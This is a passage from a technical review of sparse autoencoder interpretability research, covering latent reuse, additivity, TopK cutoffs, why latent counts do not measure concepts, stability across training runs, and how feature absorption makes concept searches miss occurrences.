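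Latent reuse also varied widely between tasks. It was 41% for addition, where neuron reuse was 4%, but only 2–5% for Boolean logic and the science questions. Without addition, average reuse would be much more similar for latents and neurons. Science questions cover many subjects, so even a perfect dictionary would use different latents for a question about planets and one about plants. The low figure for Boolean logic is hard to interpret because Gemma 2 2B got 51% of these two-way questions right in this experiment, which is close to chance, so there may have been no working mechanism to find.

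The sentence task is more informative. The model has to complete sentences such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" with the right name. Removing all 256 latents in the task circuit left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own highest-scoring latents lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20. The researchers conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name vary from example to example.

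Composites of a name and its setting would explain this, but so would atomic latents for the names, because the names themselves change. Repeating the measurement with the same two names in many places and with different objects would help separate the explanations. An atomic "Frodo" latent should then appear in most of the circuits, whereas composites of "Frodo" and a setting would still vary from circuit to circuit.

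The researchers ran one control for splitting. Larger dictionaries tend to split latents further, so if splitting is the main reason for low Reuse, a larger dictionary should lower Reuse further. They repeated the measurement on three tasks with SAEs about four times as large. Reuse stayed the same for the colour questions and the sentence task and fell slightly for addition. This counts against splitting as the main cause, at least between these two sizes, though the smaller SAEs might already have split most of the latents that mattered.

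### Whether the effects of single latents add up

A circuit is easiest to use if we can study its nodes one at a time and then combine the results. Some evidence suggests that we can. Ameisen and colleagues removed every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and found that the resulting changes in later latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. Agreement was better close to the intervention than many layers later, where errors in the transcoder had built up.

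Ma and colleagues tested whether the effects of individual latents add up when the model keeps only some of the 16 most active ones. Their "SAE additivity residual", the share of variation that a sum of individual effects leaves unexplained, was lower for SAE latents than for rotated vectors.

For each prompt, they also fitted the sum to 256 subsets of latents and used it to rank 128 others by their effect on the output. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.978, and adding a term for every pair of latents raised it to 0.996. So someone who knows the effect of each latent can usually tell which of two subsets will have the larger effect, and describing latents one at a time often works.

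The tasks were fairly simple, however, and included copying, subject-verb agreement and choosing the larger of two numbers. In all three models, the residual was higher for recalling facts than for copying or agreement. The method also holds everything fixed except the 16 selected latents, so it does not test whether the effects of hundreds of latents would add up.

A dictionary that packs an interaction into one latent also looks additive. In a real model, such an interaction would be only one of many influences on the output. Suppose the output is 1 for a blue square, plus another 1 if the object is large, and we keep or remove each latent with equal probability. With separate latents for blue, square and large, the interaction between blue and square leaves a residual of 14% of the variation. With a "blue square" latent and a "large" latent, the residual is zero. The composite hides only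 the interaction between its own parts, so a residual would remain if blue interacted with large instead.

The comparison with rotated vectors doesn't rule this out either. The rotations replace the latents' contributions with mixtures that have the same total, and a dictionary of composites can do better than those mixtures. For example, suppose three latents are active and only one, "blue square", affects the neuron that needs both features. A rotation can replace each latent's contribution with two thirds of the three latents' total, minus the original contribution. Each mixture then contains a fraction of "blue square". Summing the mixtures' individual effects leaves 23% of the neuron's variation unexplained, while summing those of the original latents leaves none.

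A low residual therefore shows that whole latents are convenient units for predicting interventions on whole latents, not that they are atomic.

In steering, the effects of individual latents predicted their combined effect much less well. Ma and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 combinations of 16 latents that CorrSteer had published for the model. They measured the overall effect on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

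| Experiment | Measure | Single effects only | With pairs of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing active latents | Rank correlation | 0.978 | 0.996 |
| Steering on MMLU-Pro | Rank correlation | 0.587 | 0.779 |
| Steering on MMLU-Pro | Variation left unexplained | 64% | 39% |

Pairs help much more in this experiment, but 39% of the variation remains unexplained even with them. Testing steering latents one at a time and then combining the best ones is therefore unreliable.

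Composite latents could partly explain why the effects of combined steering directions don't add up. If two directions both contain a part for the multiple-choice format, using them together adds that part twice, and later layers may not respond twice as strongly. But atomic latents can also interact through later layers, and steering can push a model into unusual states where effects are no longer additive. Ma and colleagues did not classify the latents as composite or atomic, or separate these causes.

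Good reconstruction also does not guarantee that the effects of single features will add up. One comparison covered six SAEs for one layer of Gemma 3 1B on three tasks. Choosing a subset of features by summing their single effects may produce a smaller output than the best available subset. The size of this shortfall was almost unrelated to how well the SAE had reconstructed the prompt's activations, with correlations below 0.03, while its correlations with the additivity residual were between 0.20 and 0.24.

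### Latents near the cutoff

The rule that decides which latents fire can also change a circuit. Li found in November 2026 that setting one latent to zero usually changed which latents were active in a TopK SAE at the next layer. Most of the public SAEs in the test keep only 16 latents per token, and the highest-scoring latent left out often falls just below the cutoff.

Latents that enter or leave the active set also change abruptly. When a latent's score rises just past the cutoff, its value jumps from zero to about the cutoff. For the median latent that entered or left, the value changed 6 to 10 times as much as the score.

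A comparison with ReLU SAEs, which keep every positive score, suggests that the selection rule is largely responsible. Li ran the same test on a pair of ReLU SAEs. At least one latent switched on or off in 69% of cases, but such latents accounted for only 5% of the squared change in values on average, compared with 73–84% for the public TopK pairs. A ReLU latent rises gradually from zero, so it can switch on without changing much in value. The ReLU SAEs may also contain composites, so composites alone don't explain the difference.

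Composites could still make the effect of a cutoff harder to read. Suppose an SAE of nine composites keeps only the highest-scoring latent, and an ambiguous purple square has readings of 0.52 for blue, 0.48 for red and 1 for square. The SAE selects "blue square". If an intervention lowers the reading for blue to 0.47, the SAE selects "red square" instead. The graph's only square node is replaced by a different one, although the shape hasn't changed. An atomic SAE that keeps two latents would replace "blue" with "red" and keep "square". Li did not compare composites with atoms, so how often this happens in real SAEs is unknown.

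Some of the switching comes from the SAE, not the model. Li traced the corrected graph's poorer predictions of the model's verb choice to the latents that enter and leave. When the SAE decodes them, they imply a larger change in the model's activations than actually occurs.

The cutoff also affects comparisons between separately trained SAEs. When Li transferred a graph from one training run to another and kept only the latents selected in both, much of the graph disappeared. The missing part consisted of latents that scored just below the cutoff. A latent's absence from a graph is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept. Researchers should check the scores of latents that narrowly missed selection before drawing that conclusion.

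## Why counting latents does not count concepts

The number of latents in an SAE's dictionary can differ from the number of concepts in the model, even though the dictionary looks like an inventory of them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) suggested that a model might have a "basic set" of meaningful directions that combine to form more complex ones, but they took no position on whether these units really exist in the model or are just a convenient description. A full list of features could matter for safety. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) describe the hope that researchers could enumerate every feature in a model and then check, for example, that the model will never lie.

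### What a count assumes

The number of latents is a reliable count of concepts only if every latent stands for one indivisible concept, no two latents stand for the same concept, and every concept has a latent. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is atomic, complete and unique, and argue that SAEs do not find such a set.

Researchers choose the number of latents in a dictionary before training, so that number doesn't measure how many concepts the model has. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons, while the model's concepts stayed the same.

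The number of live latents, those that fire, depends on how much text the researchers check as well as on training. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) defines a dead latent as one that did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. A latent for something that comes up once in a billion tokens would probably count as dead, even if it worked perfectly.

The number of neurons does not set a useful upper limit on the number of features either. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that a layer can store m features using a number of neurons proportional to k² log m, if at most k features are present at once and each can be read approximately from a weighted sum of the neurons. For a fixed k, squaring the number of features therefore only doubles this number of neurons. The result does not show how many features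 a trained model actually stores.

### How composites inflate a count and shared latents shrink it

Suppose every input has k attributes, and each attribute takes one of n values. An atomic dictionary needs kn latents, one for each value. A fully composite dictionary needs nᵏ, one for each combination. With three attributes of ten values each, several dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly:

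| Dictionary | Number of latents | Active on each input |
|---|---|---|
| One latent per value | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 3 |
| Two attributes combined, the third separate | 100 + 10 = 110 | 2 |
| All three attributes combined | 1,000 | 1 |

The concepts are the same in each row. The composite dictionary also needs latents only for combinations that occur in the text, so if only 200 of the 1,000 occur, 200 latents are enough. Its size then depends more on the variety of the text than on the number of concepts.

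A large number of latents doesn't guarantee a large number of concepts. In principle, 24 features have about 16.8 million combinations, more than the number of live latents in the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained. A language model almost certainly has more than 24 concepts, but the latent count alone doesn't show this.

The number of latents can also be lower than the number of features. In the earlier example where blue and square always occur together, five latents cover all six features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of someone who always sees a tree and a sidewalk together and could use the single word "sidewalktree" for both. No method that uses only the data can separate two features that always occur together.

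Small dictionaries also merge concepts that occur separately. Peng and colleagues studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In a 4,096-latent dictionary for a Gemini embedding model, they found one latent that covered the word "transform", the idea of change, the Transformers franchise, electrical transformers and mathematical transformations. A larger dictionary had a separate latent for each.

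The number of latents can even equal the number of features by accident. In the variant where every triangle is blue, absorption leaves six latents for six features, although the "triangle" latent is a composite.

### Comparing dictionaries by stitching

If larger dictionaries only split or combined what smaller ones already contained, their extra latents would add nothing to a count of concepts. Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to test this. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and turned each of the smaller ones into the next size up:

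1. For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one.
2. If the cosine similarity was below 0.7, they classed the latent as novel. Otherwise, they classed it as a reconstruction latent.
3. They added the novel latents to the smaller SAE one at a time and measured the reconstruction error.
4. They linked reconstruction latents to every latent in the smaller SAE with a similarity above 0.7, and swapped each linked group for its counterparts.

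A reconstruction latent is swapped in because it mostly repeats information the smaller SAE already has. Suppose we add "blue square" to a dictionary of six atomic latents. On a blue square, the reconstruction becomes 2 blue + 2 square, and the squared error rises from 0 to 2. "Blue square" has a similarity of about 0.71 with both "blue" and "square", so it just qualifies as a reconstruction latent. Every composite is linked to a colour and a shape, which joins all fifteen latents into one group. Swapping the six atomic latents for the nine composites keeps the error at zero and halves the number of active latents, but it makes the dictionary 50% larger without covering any new concepts.

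In GPT-2, adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one tended to reduce the smaller SAE's error if their similarity to its closest latent was below 0.7, and to increase it if they were more similar. Leask and colleagues classed 657 of the latents in an SAE with 1,536 as novel compared with one with 768. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them fires on "make sure", and its similarity to the closest latent in the smaller SAE was about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent fired than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE was therefore missing information, not just describing it more broadly.

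The 657 novel latents make up 43% of the larger dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, which shares two authors with the stitching study, later put the share at one third when a dictionary doubles in size. That figure doesn't match this pair of dictionaries, though it may describe other pairs or an average.

It also doesn't follow that the other 57% are redundant. These 879 latents cover roughly what the smaller SAE covered with at most 768, so at least 111 are extra. If each novel latent were a new concept and each of the smaller SAE's latents an existing one, the total would be 1,425, not far below the larger SAE's 1,536 latents.

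But a novel latent need not be a new concept. In the example with three attributes of ten values each, a latent that combines one value from each attribute in equal parts has a similarity of 0.58 with each of the three corresponding atomic latents. This is below the 0.7 threshold, so all 1,000 composites would count as novel compared with the 30 atoms, although they contain nothing new. Adding one of these composites to the atomic dictionary raises the squared error from 0 to 3 on the inputs where it fires, so measuring the error would reveal the mistake.

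The classification also depends on the model. For two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Leask and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.4 because latents above that level tended to increase the error. Shares of novel latents based on different thresholds are not directly comparable.

Some reconstruction latents in the larger SAE resembled more than one latent in the smaller SAE. Ordinary feature splitting does not predict this, since it replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones. If the two latents from the smaller SAE are perpendicular, a direction with a similarity above 0.7 to both must be almost entirely a combination of them, as "blue square" is. If they point in similar directions, the larger SAE's latent may lie between them. Leask and colleagues allow for both possibilities.

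### Rare concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues tested much larger dictionaries in 2024, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how coverage changes over a wide range of sizes:

| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 million | 2% | About 1.0 million |
| About 4 million | 35% | About 2.7 million |
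| About 34 million | 65% | About 12 million |

The growing share of dead latents is weak evidence that the SAE was running out of concepts to find. The researchers expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents, and they found latents for only about 60% of London boroughs in the largest dictionary, even though Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them.

To find out which concepts had latents, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a concept's name and took the five latents that fired most strongly on its last token. Claude described these latents, and a person judged whether any description was specific to the concept. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, whether a concept had a latent depended strongly on how often its name appeared in text. With N live latents, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1/N. By this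 rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance.

The number of live latents is a rough guide to how rare a concept can be and still get its own latent, but not to how many concepts remain to be found. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total number of concepts and thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of it.

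A dictionary can also represent a concept that has no latent of its own. They point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. An atomic dictionary might work this way, and would then do badly on a test that requires one latent per city.

Splitting makes the number of concepts more uncertain. A single "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. These eleven might be separate concepts, or composites that each combine San Francisco with something more specific. If the composites replaced the general latent, there would be twelve atomic concepts, San Francisco and the eleven specific parts.

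### Whether a second training run finds the same latents

If SAEs found a model's true units, retraining one from different random starting values should find the same units. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of equal size and found that 94% of latents had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement. They paired latents one to one and required both the encoder and decoder directions to match. In Pythia 160M SAEs with about 32,000 latents, 42% of the latents matched, and in Llama 3 8B SAEs with 131,000 latents, 30% did.

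The type of SAE explains part of the difference. Paulo and Belrose mainly used TopK SAEs, but found more agreement among SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. Agreement fell as they enlarged the dictionary. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average match of 93.3% between five runs of an SAE with only 15 latents.

Pooling latents from many runs doesn't produce a stable total. In nine runs of the Pythia SAE, about 35% of the latents in each run had no match in any other run. Roughly 103,000 latents therefore appeared in only one run, more than three times the number in a single dictionary. The unmatched share fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. If the share keeps following that curve, every new run will add new latents to the pool.

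In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. With a ReLU SAE of similar sparsity, 81% were stable and almost none were unstable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs.

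Counting only stable latents may seem like a way around the problem, but that number also depends on the dictionary. In a separate comparison of TopK SAEs at the same layer, Gerasimov and colleagues varied the size:

| Dictionary size | Share of stable latents | Number of stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 44.7% | About 7,300 |
| 32,768 | 44.0% | About 14,400 |
| 65,536 | 43.2% | About 28,300 |

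The number of stable latents almost doubled each time the dictionary size doubled. The trend in unstable latents varied more between models and layers. Over the same range of dictionary sizes, their share fell from 22% to 9% at an earlier layer of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at one layer of Pythia 160M.

Unstable latents do reflect something in the model. They mostly respond to spelling, for example to words that begin with particular letters, and removing them does much less damage than removing stable ones. Individual unstable latents rarely recur across runs, but the group occupies much the same part of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that SAEs often divide this shared region in different ways, and an artificial example with overlapping features behaved as they expected. If this is right, a pooled count includes the same content many times, divided differently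 each time.

Stability across runs is also not evidence that a latent is atomic. The sparsity penalty favours composite latents such as "blue square" in every run, so all nine composites could appear every time.

### Evidence that some latents persist

Peng and colleagues make the best case that a count of latents might eventually be meaningful. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a counterpart in every larger dictionary. They argue that a dictionary of limited size learns the most common atomic features first and that larger dictionaries keep them, provided that enough latents can be active at once.

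Their theory also predicts that general latents lost through splitting should return in larger dictionaries, and they found examples of this. In the dictionary with 512 latents, one latent fired on at least 88% of each group of words starting with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". In the dictionary with 2,048, the corresponding latent fired on only 24% of the "ab" words, and other latents were composites of "starts with a" and a specific pair of letters. In the dictionary with 131,072, one latent again covered the whole family of words, alongside separate latents for the pairs. The temporary loss disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones.

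They also proved that under certain conditions the atomic dictionary is the only efficient one. Any other dictionary that reconstructs every input exactly must have more latents or, if it has fewer, sometimes use at least twice as many at once. The theorem requires that features occur in every combination, with strengths that vary freely. The coloured shapes don't meet these requirements, because no object is both red and blue, and each feature is either fully present or absent. The example therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, even though its nine composites need only one active latent instead of two.

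Composites are less efficient when the features they combine vary in strength. Suppose a pale blue square is represented as ½ blue + square. The best multiple of the "blue square" direction leaves a squared error of 0.125, a tenth of the vector's squared length. Removing that error takes a second latent, so the composite dictionary then needs two latents, as many as the atomic dictionary. How far this protects real dictionaries from composites depends on how independently a model's features vary and how much error the SAE tolerates.

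Roughly 2,900 directions from the dictionary of 4,096 persist, equal to about 2% of the largest dictionary. Their persistence doesn't show that the other 98% of the largest dictionary's latents are atomic. The researchers treated latents from the largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms when they analysed the smaller ones, and they have not yet tested the theory on the internal layers of language models.

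### What other numbers can tell us

Counting meta-latents instead of latents has the same problem. Leask and colleagues chose the size of their meta-SAE in advance, so its 2,304 meta-latents are not a finding about GPT-2. Someone could instead look for the smallest meta-SAE that reconstructs the latents' directions well, but its size would depend on how many meta-latents each direction may use. In the coloured-shapes example, the minimum is six if two meta-latents can be active at once and nine if only one can.

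Reporting results at several dictionary sizes is more informative than at just one, especially if the report includes the number of live latents, the average number active and the reconstruction error at each size. Stitching can also show how many latents are novel at each step. If the number of novel latents fell towards zero while the error was also small, that would suggest that few new directions were left for the SAE to find. Some of the directions already found could still be composites, so the number of latents at that plateau would not necessarily be the number of concepts.

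Researchers can list concepts from a particular subject in advance and report how many have their own latents, as Templeton and colleagues did with London boroughs. This does count concepts, but only those on the list.

*Position* (2025) also recommends reporting how closely two separately trained dictionaries agree, measured by the average correlation between matched latents. A score near 1 would show that the count does not depend on the random starting values. Two runs that learned the same nine coloured-shape composites would get a perfect score, even though both would overstate the number of features by half.

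## How a search for a concept can miss it

A safety auditor usually wants to know whether a model represents a particular concept, such as deception or an intention to cause harm, and on which inputs. SAEs seem well suited to this because each latent comes with examples of text it fires on, and often a written label. But a dictionary of composites may have no latent for the concept alone, or may have one that fires on only some of the concept's occurrences.

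### Four ways to look for a latent

The quickest method is to search the labels, which a language model usually writes after seeing texts on which the latent fires. An auditor can also read these texts, starting with the strongest activations. With labelled examples of the concept, they can rank latents by how differently they fire when the concept is present. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, use this score:

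score = |average value with the concept − average value without it|

Finally, the auditor can train a probe on the labelled examples and look for latents whose decoder directions resemble the probe's direction.

The table shows the result of searching for "blue" in two of the coloured-shapes dictionaries, if all objects are equally common and the probe reads the blue direction exactly:

| Method | Nine composites | Six latents, every triangle blue |
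|---|---|---|
| Search the labels | Three latents, if their labels mention colour | "Blue" only |
| Read the top examples | Each blue latent shows a single shape | "Blue" shows circles and squares |
| Rank on labelled data | Three latents tie at 0.47 | "Blue" is first at 0.67, "triangle" fourth at 0.47 |
| Compare decoders with a probe | Three latents tie at 0.71 | "Blue" scores 1, "triangle" 0.71 |

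With nine composites, an auditor can still find blue by noticing what the three latents have in common, but this depends on their labels. If the language model had labeled one of them "square objects", a search for "blue" would miss that latent. A search for "German" would probably not return the Einstein latent, although its decoder direction has a component for German names and words.

The second dictionary is more misleading because it has a latent called "blue", whose examples are all blue. Checking top examples can catch a latent firing on the wrong inputs, but not failing to fire on the right ones. Chanin and colleagues note that even the more rigorous earlier studies mostly checked only for wrong firings. Ranking latents on labelled data puts "triangle" behind "red" and "green", whose absence also indicates blue, and an auditor might dismiss "triangle" as a shape that happens to go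 with the colour.

Comparing decoder directions works best in the example but is harder in a real model. Chanin and colleagues found that latents that had absorbed a general feature typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.05 to 0.15 with a probe for it. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions. Among 16,000 random directions in that space, the closest to a given probe would have a cosine similarity of about 0.08, so some absorbing latents would be no closer to the probe than a random direction could be by chance. Comparing encoders would miss the absorbing latent in the example, because the encoder of "triangle" responds only to the shape.

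### How much one latent finds

Recall is the share of a concept's occurrences that a search finds, and precision is the share of its hits that are correct. Suppose five composites cover a concept such as deception, each in a different setting (sales, games, politics and so on). They fire on 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10% of its occurrences, with no overlap and no false alarms. The table also gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half.

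| Latents used | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best single latent fires on 40% of the concept's occurrences, and it takes four latents to reach 90%. An auditor who relied on the best one would underestimate the concept's frequency by more than half, and might not notice because every hit would be correct.

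The missed occurrences are also concentrated in particular settings. If the best latent covers only deception in sales, it misses every case in the other four settings, which may include the most dangerous ones.

Labelled data helps only if it covers every setting where the concept appears. If all the auditor's examples come from sales, the first latent has perfect recall in testing but 40% recall in use. Even if the auditor draws 20 examples at random from all settings, a composite that covers 10% of the concept's occurrences has a 12% chance of firing on none of the 20.

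### Why a missing latent does not show that a concept is absent

The nine-composite dictionary has no latent for blue alone, even though the model represents blue. Composites are only one possible reason for a missing latent. The concept may be too rare to get a latent in a dictionary of that size, as some London boroughs were in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary. It may also lie in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

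Such misses may be common. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial activations, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the known features. If the same rate applied to an auditor's concept, more than nine searches in ten would fail even if the model had the concept. An auditor who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model had it should therefore lower that estimate only to about 48% after finding no latent. The recovery rate for a common concept in a real model may be much higher, but auditors seldom know what it is.

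A probe trained on the model's raw activations is a better test of whether a concept is absent. If the probe can't distinguish texts with the concept from texts without it, even with good, varied examples, the model probably doesn't represent the concept at that layer in a form a simple classifier can read. The model could still represent it in a more complicated form or at another layer.

### First letters

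To measure recall in a real model, researchers need a concept they can identify every time it occurs. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letters of words. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts listing a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the activations on the new word and trained a probe for each letter on 80% of the words, keeping the rest for testing. For each letter, they found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe. They did this for every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection that reads the model's main stream of activations and has about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

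No SAE did as well as the probes. SAEs with few active latents per token tended to have letter latents with high precision but low recall. In SAEs with many active latents, recall tended to be higher but precision lower, so researchers can't fix the problem just by letting more latents fire.

One latent at layer 3 appeared to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. Its recall was therefore at least 68%, which is what it would be if the latent fired only on S words. In a sample prompt with several S words, it fired on all of them except "short", the case of absorption mentioned earlier.

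The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent did on other S words, so the two latents added similar amounts of the "starts with S" direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than removing any other latent did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the part of its decoder direction that lay along the probe, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. This shows that the model used that part of the latent, which a meta-SAE's decomposition does not show.

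Chanin and colleagues also tried to recover the missed words by adding more latents, up to 15 per letter. This helps with ordinary feature splitting. At one layer, one latent covered words starting with a lowercase "l" and another covered those starting with a capital. Using both raised F1 by about 0.08, but each further latent added less than 0.01. An absorbing latent often covers only one word and its variants, so an auditor may need a great many of them to recover what the main latent misses. The example with five composites is optimistic because each of its latents covers at least a tenth of the occurrences.

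### Measuring absorption

Low recall can have several causes, so Chanin and colleagues defined a measure of absorption in particular. They took the words that a probe classified correctly but on which all the main latents for that letter were silent. They counted a word as absorbed if removing one other latent had the largest effect on the model's answer, at least 1.0 more than removing any other, and if that latent had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. Then

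absorption rate = absorbed words / words the probe classifies correctly

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including those trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. It varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers.

The measure probably undercounts absorption, as Chanin and colleagues acknowledge. It misses words on which several latents share the absorbed feature and words on which the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will write the answer, so removing latents at the original word has little effect.

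Weak firing is easy to produce in an artificial example. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general feature vary a little, its latent still fired alongside the specific feature, but with a value of 0.22 instead of 1. If the general feature's strength fell to 0.75, its latent did not fire at all. An auditor who counted only activations above, say, 0.5 would miss both cases.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, revised the measure to include such cases. They no longer remove latents. Instead, they calculate how much each latent writes along the probe direction. If M is the total from the main latents and A is the total from the other latents that write in that direction, then

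absorption score = A / (A + M)

The score is computed for each word that the probe classifies correctly and for which the main latents supply less of the direction than the original activation contains. Other correctly classified words score zero, and an SAE's score is the average over all correctly classified words. In the artificial example, the general feature's latent supplies 0.22 of the feature. If the reconstruction is exact, the specific latent supplies the other 0.78, so the score is 0.78. The original measure would count no absorption, because the main latent is still active.

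This version works at every layer and detects absorption by several latents at once, but it may overcount. In Karvonen and colleagues' settings, any other latent that writes a positive amount along the probe direction contributes to A, however small its cosine with that direction. Some of that contribution could come from accidental overlap between directions. The score also doesn't directly measure recall. A latent that fires weakly on every S word has perfect recall if any activation counts as a hit, even if its absorption score is high.

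For most dictionary designs, larger dictionaries also had more absorption under the revised scores. An auditor who switches to a larger dictionary to find rare concepts may therefore lose recall on general ones, although some training methods reduce this trade-off.

### Adding adjectives to a noun

The experiments on first letters compare different words. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, kept the word the same and changed its description. If latents worked like a list of properties, "yellow shovel" should activate the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". The researchers tested this with 200 noun phrases, adding up to five adjectives for colour, size, condition and similar properties. They put each phrase into the same short sentence and recorded which latents fired on the noun. The loss is

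lost share = latents active on the bare noun but not on the described noun / latents active on the bare noun

Adding adjectives to a noun typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents. The first adjective usually caused the largest drop, and each further one removed a smaller but still substantial share of the remaining latents. Going from one adjective to five raised the total loss by about 20 percentage points. Losses were greater in later layers, where one adjective often switched off about half of the noun's latents. The pattern was similar in models from GPT-2 small to Gemma 3 27B.

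TopK dictionaries must lose some latents when the adjective adds new ones, because a fixed number fire on each token. If that number is 32 and the adjective brings in eight new latents, eight old ones have to switch off, a loss of 25%. ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries have no such limit, and most of the SAEs in the study were of these types, so the limit can't explain the general result.

Composite latents could explain this. For example, a dictionary might have one latent for a plain shovel and another for a yellow shovel. Bolik and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial features that occurred independently, and these SAEs mostly still used each feature's latents when two features appeared together. Learning combinations has little benefit when features are independent, but adjectives and nouns in real text are far from independent.

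However, the researchers doubt that absorption is the main cause. The Gemma SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, yet their losses followed much the same pattern as those of other types. This comparison is imperfect because the other SAEs were trained on different models. The researchers also tested whether interference between overlapping directions could explain the losses, by adding random mixtures of decoder directions to the activations. In some layers this switched off about as many latents as adjectives did, but the losses followed a different pattern across layers.

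Part of the change may also come from the model itself. A language model processes "shovel" differently after "yellow", so the activations on the noun contain different information, and even a perfect dictionary would use different latents. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents would have fired at an earlier layer of the same phrase. The information may have been present in the earlier layers but no longer needed in the later ones. Probes for the nouns, applied with and without adjectives, would show how much of the information remained, but Bolik and colleagues compared only latents.

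Latents chosen using simple examples can miss the same concept in longer phrases. Suppose an auditor looks for mentions of bombs using a latent that fires on the bare word "bomb", and adding an adjective switches off half of the noun's latents. If this latent is as likely as any other to switch off, the auditor will miss half of the mentions of bombs that include an adjective. Using three latents and counting any activation as a hit would raise recall to 87.5% if the losses were independent, though it would probably add false alarms. The most useful latents might survive more often than average, but lost latents scored only slightly lower than surviving ones on automated interpretability.

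### Probes trained on raw activations

Composite latents do not affect a probe that reads the model's activations directly. In the coloured-shapes example, a probe that reads the blue direction finds every blue object. A probe trained on the nine latents can do as well, but only if it uses all three blue composites.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They used activations from Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE probe, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 latents with the highest difference scores. They trained the other probes directly on the activations, using five standard methods, including logistic regression.

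They then tested whether adding SAE probes to a researcher's standard methods would improve performance. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on new data. With plenty of training data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUC was slightly lower than with the standard methods alone. Adding SAE probes also didn't improve the average when training examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. When some training labels were wrong, they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and it again did no better.

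Probes using more latents did better. This would happen if several latents shared each concept, but extra latents also add other information, so the improvement isn't specific to composites. The results also don't measure recall directly, because a latent with no false alarms can reach an AUC of 0.70 while missing 60% of the concept's occurrences, as the earlier table shows.

The SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, the probe was trained to detect "living room" in English sentences and tested on other languages. Its eight highest-ranked latents included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent that a language model judged most relevant raised the AUC on the changed data by 0.024. The ranking had therefore included latents that happened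 to correlate with the concept in the training data, so using more latents to improve recall can make a probe worse on changed data.

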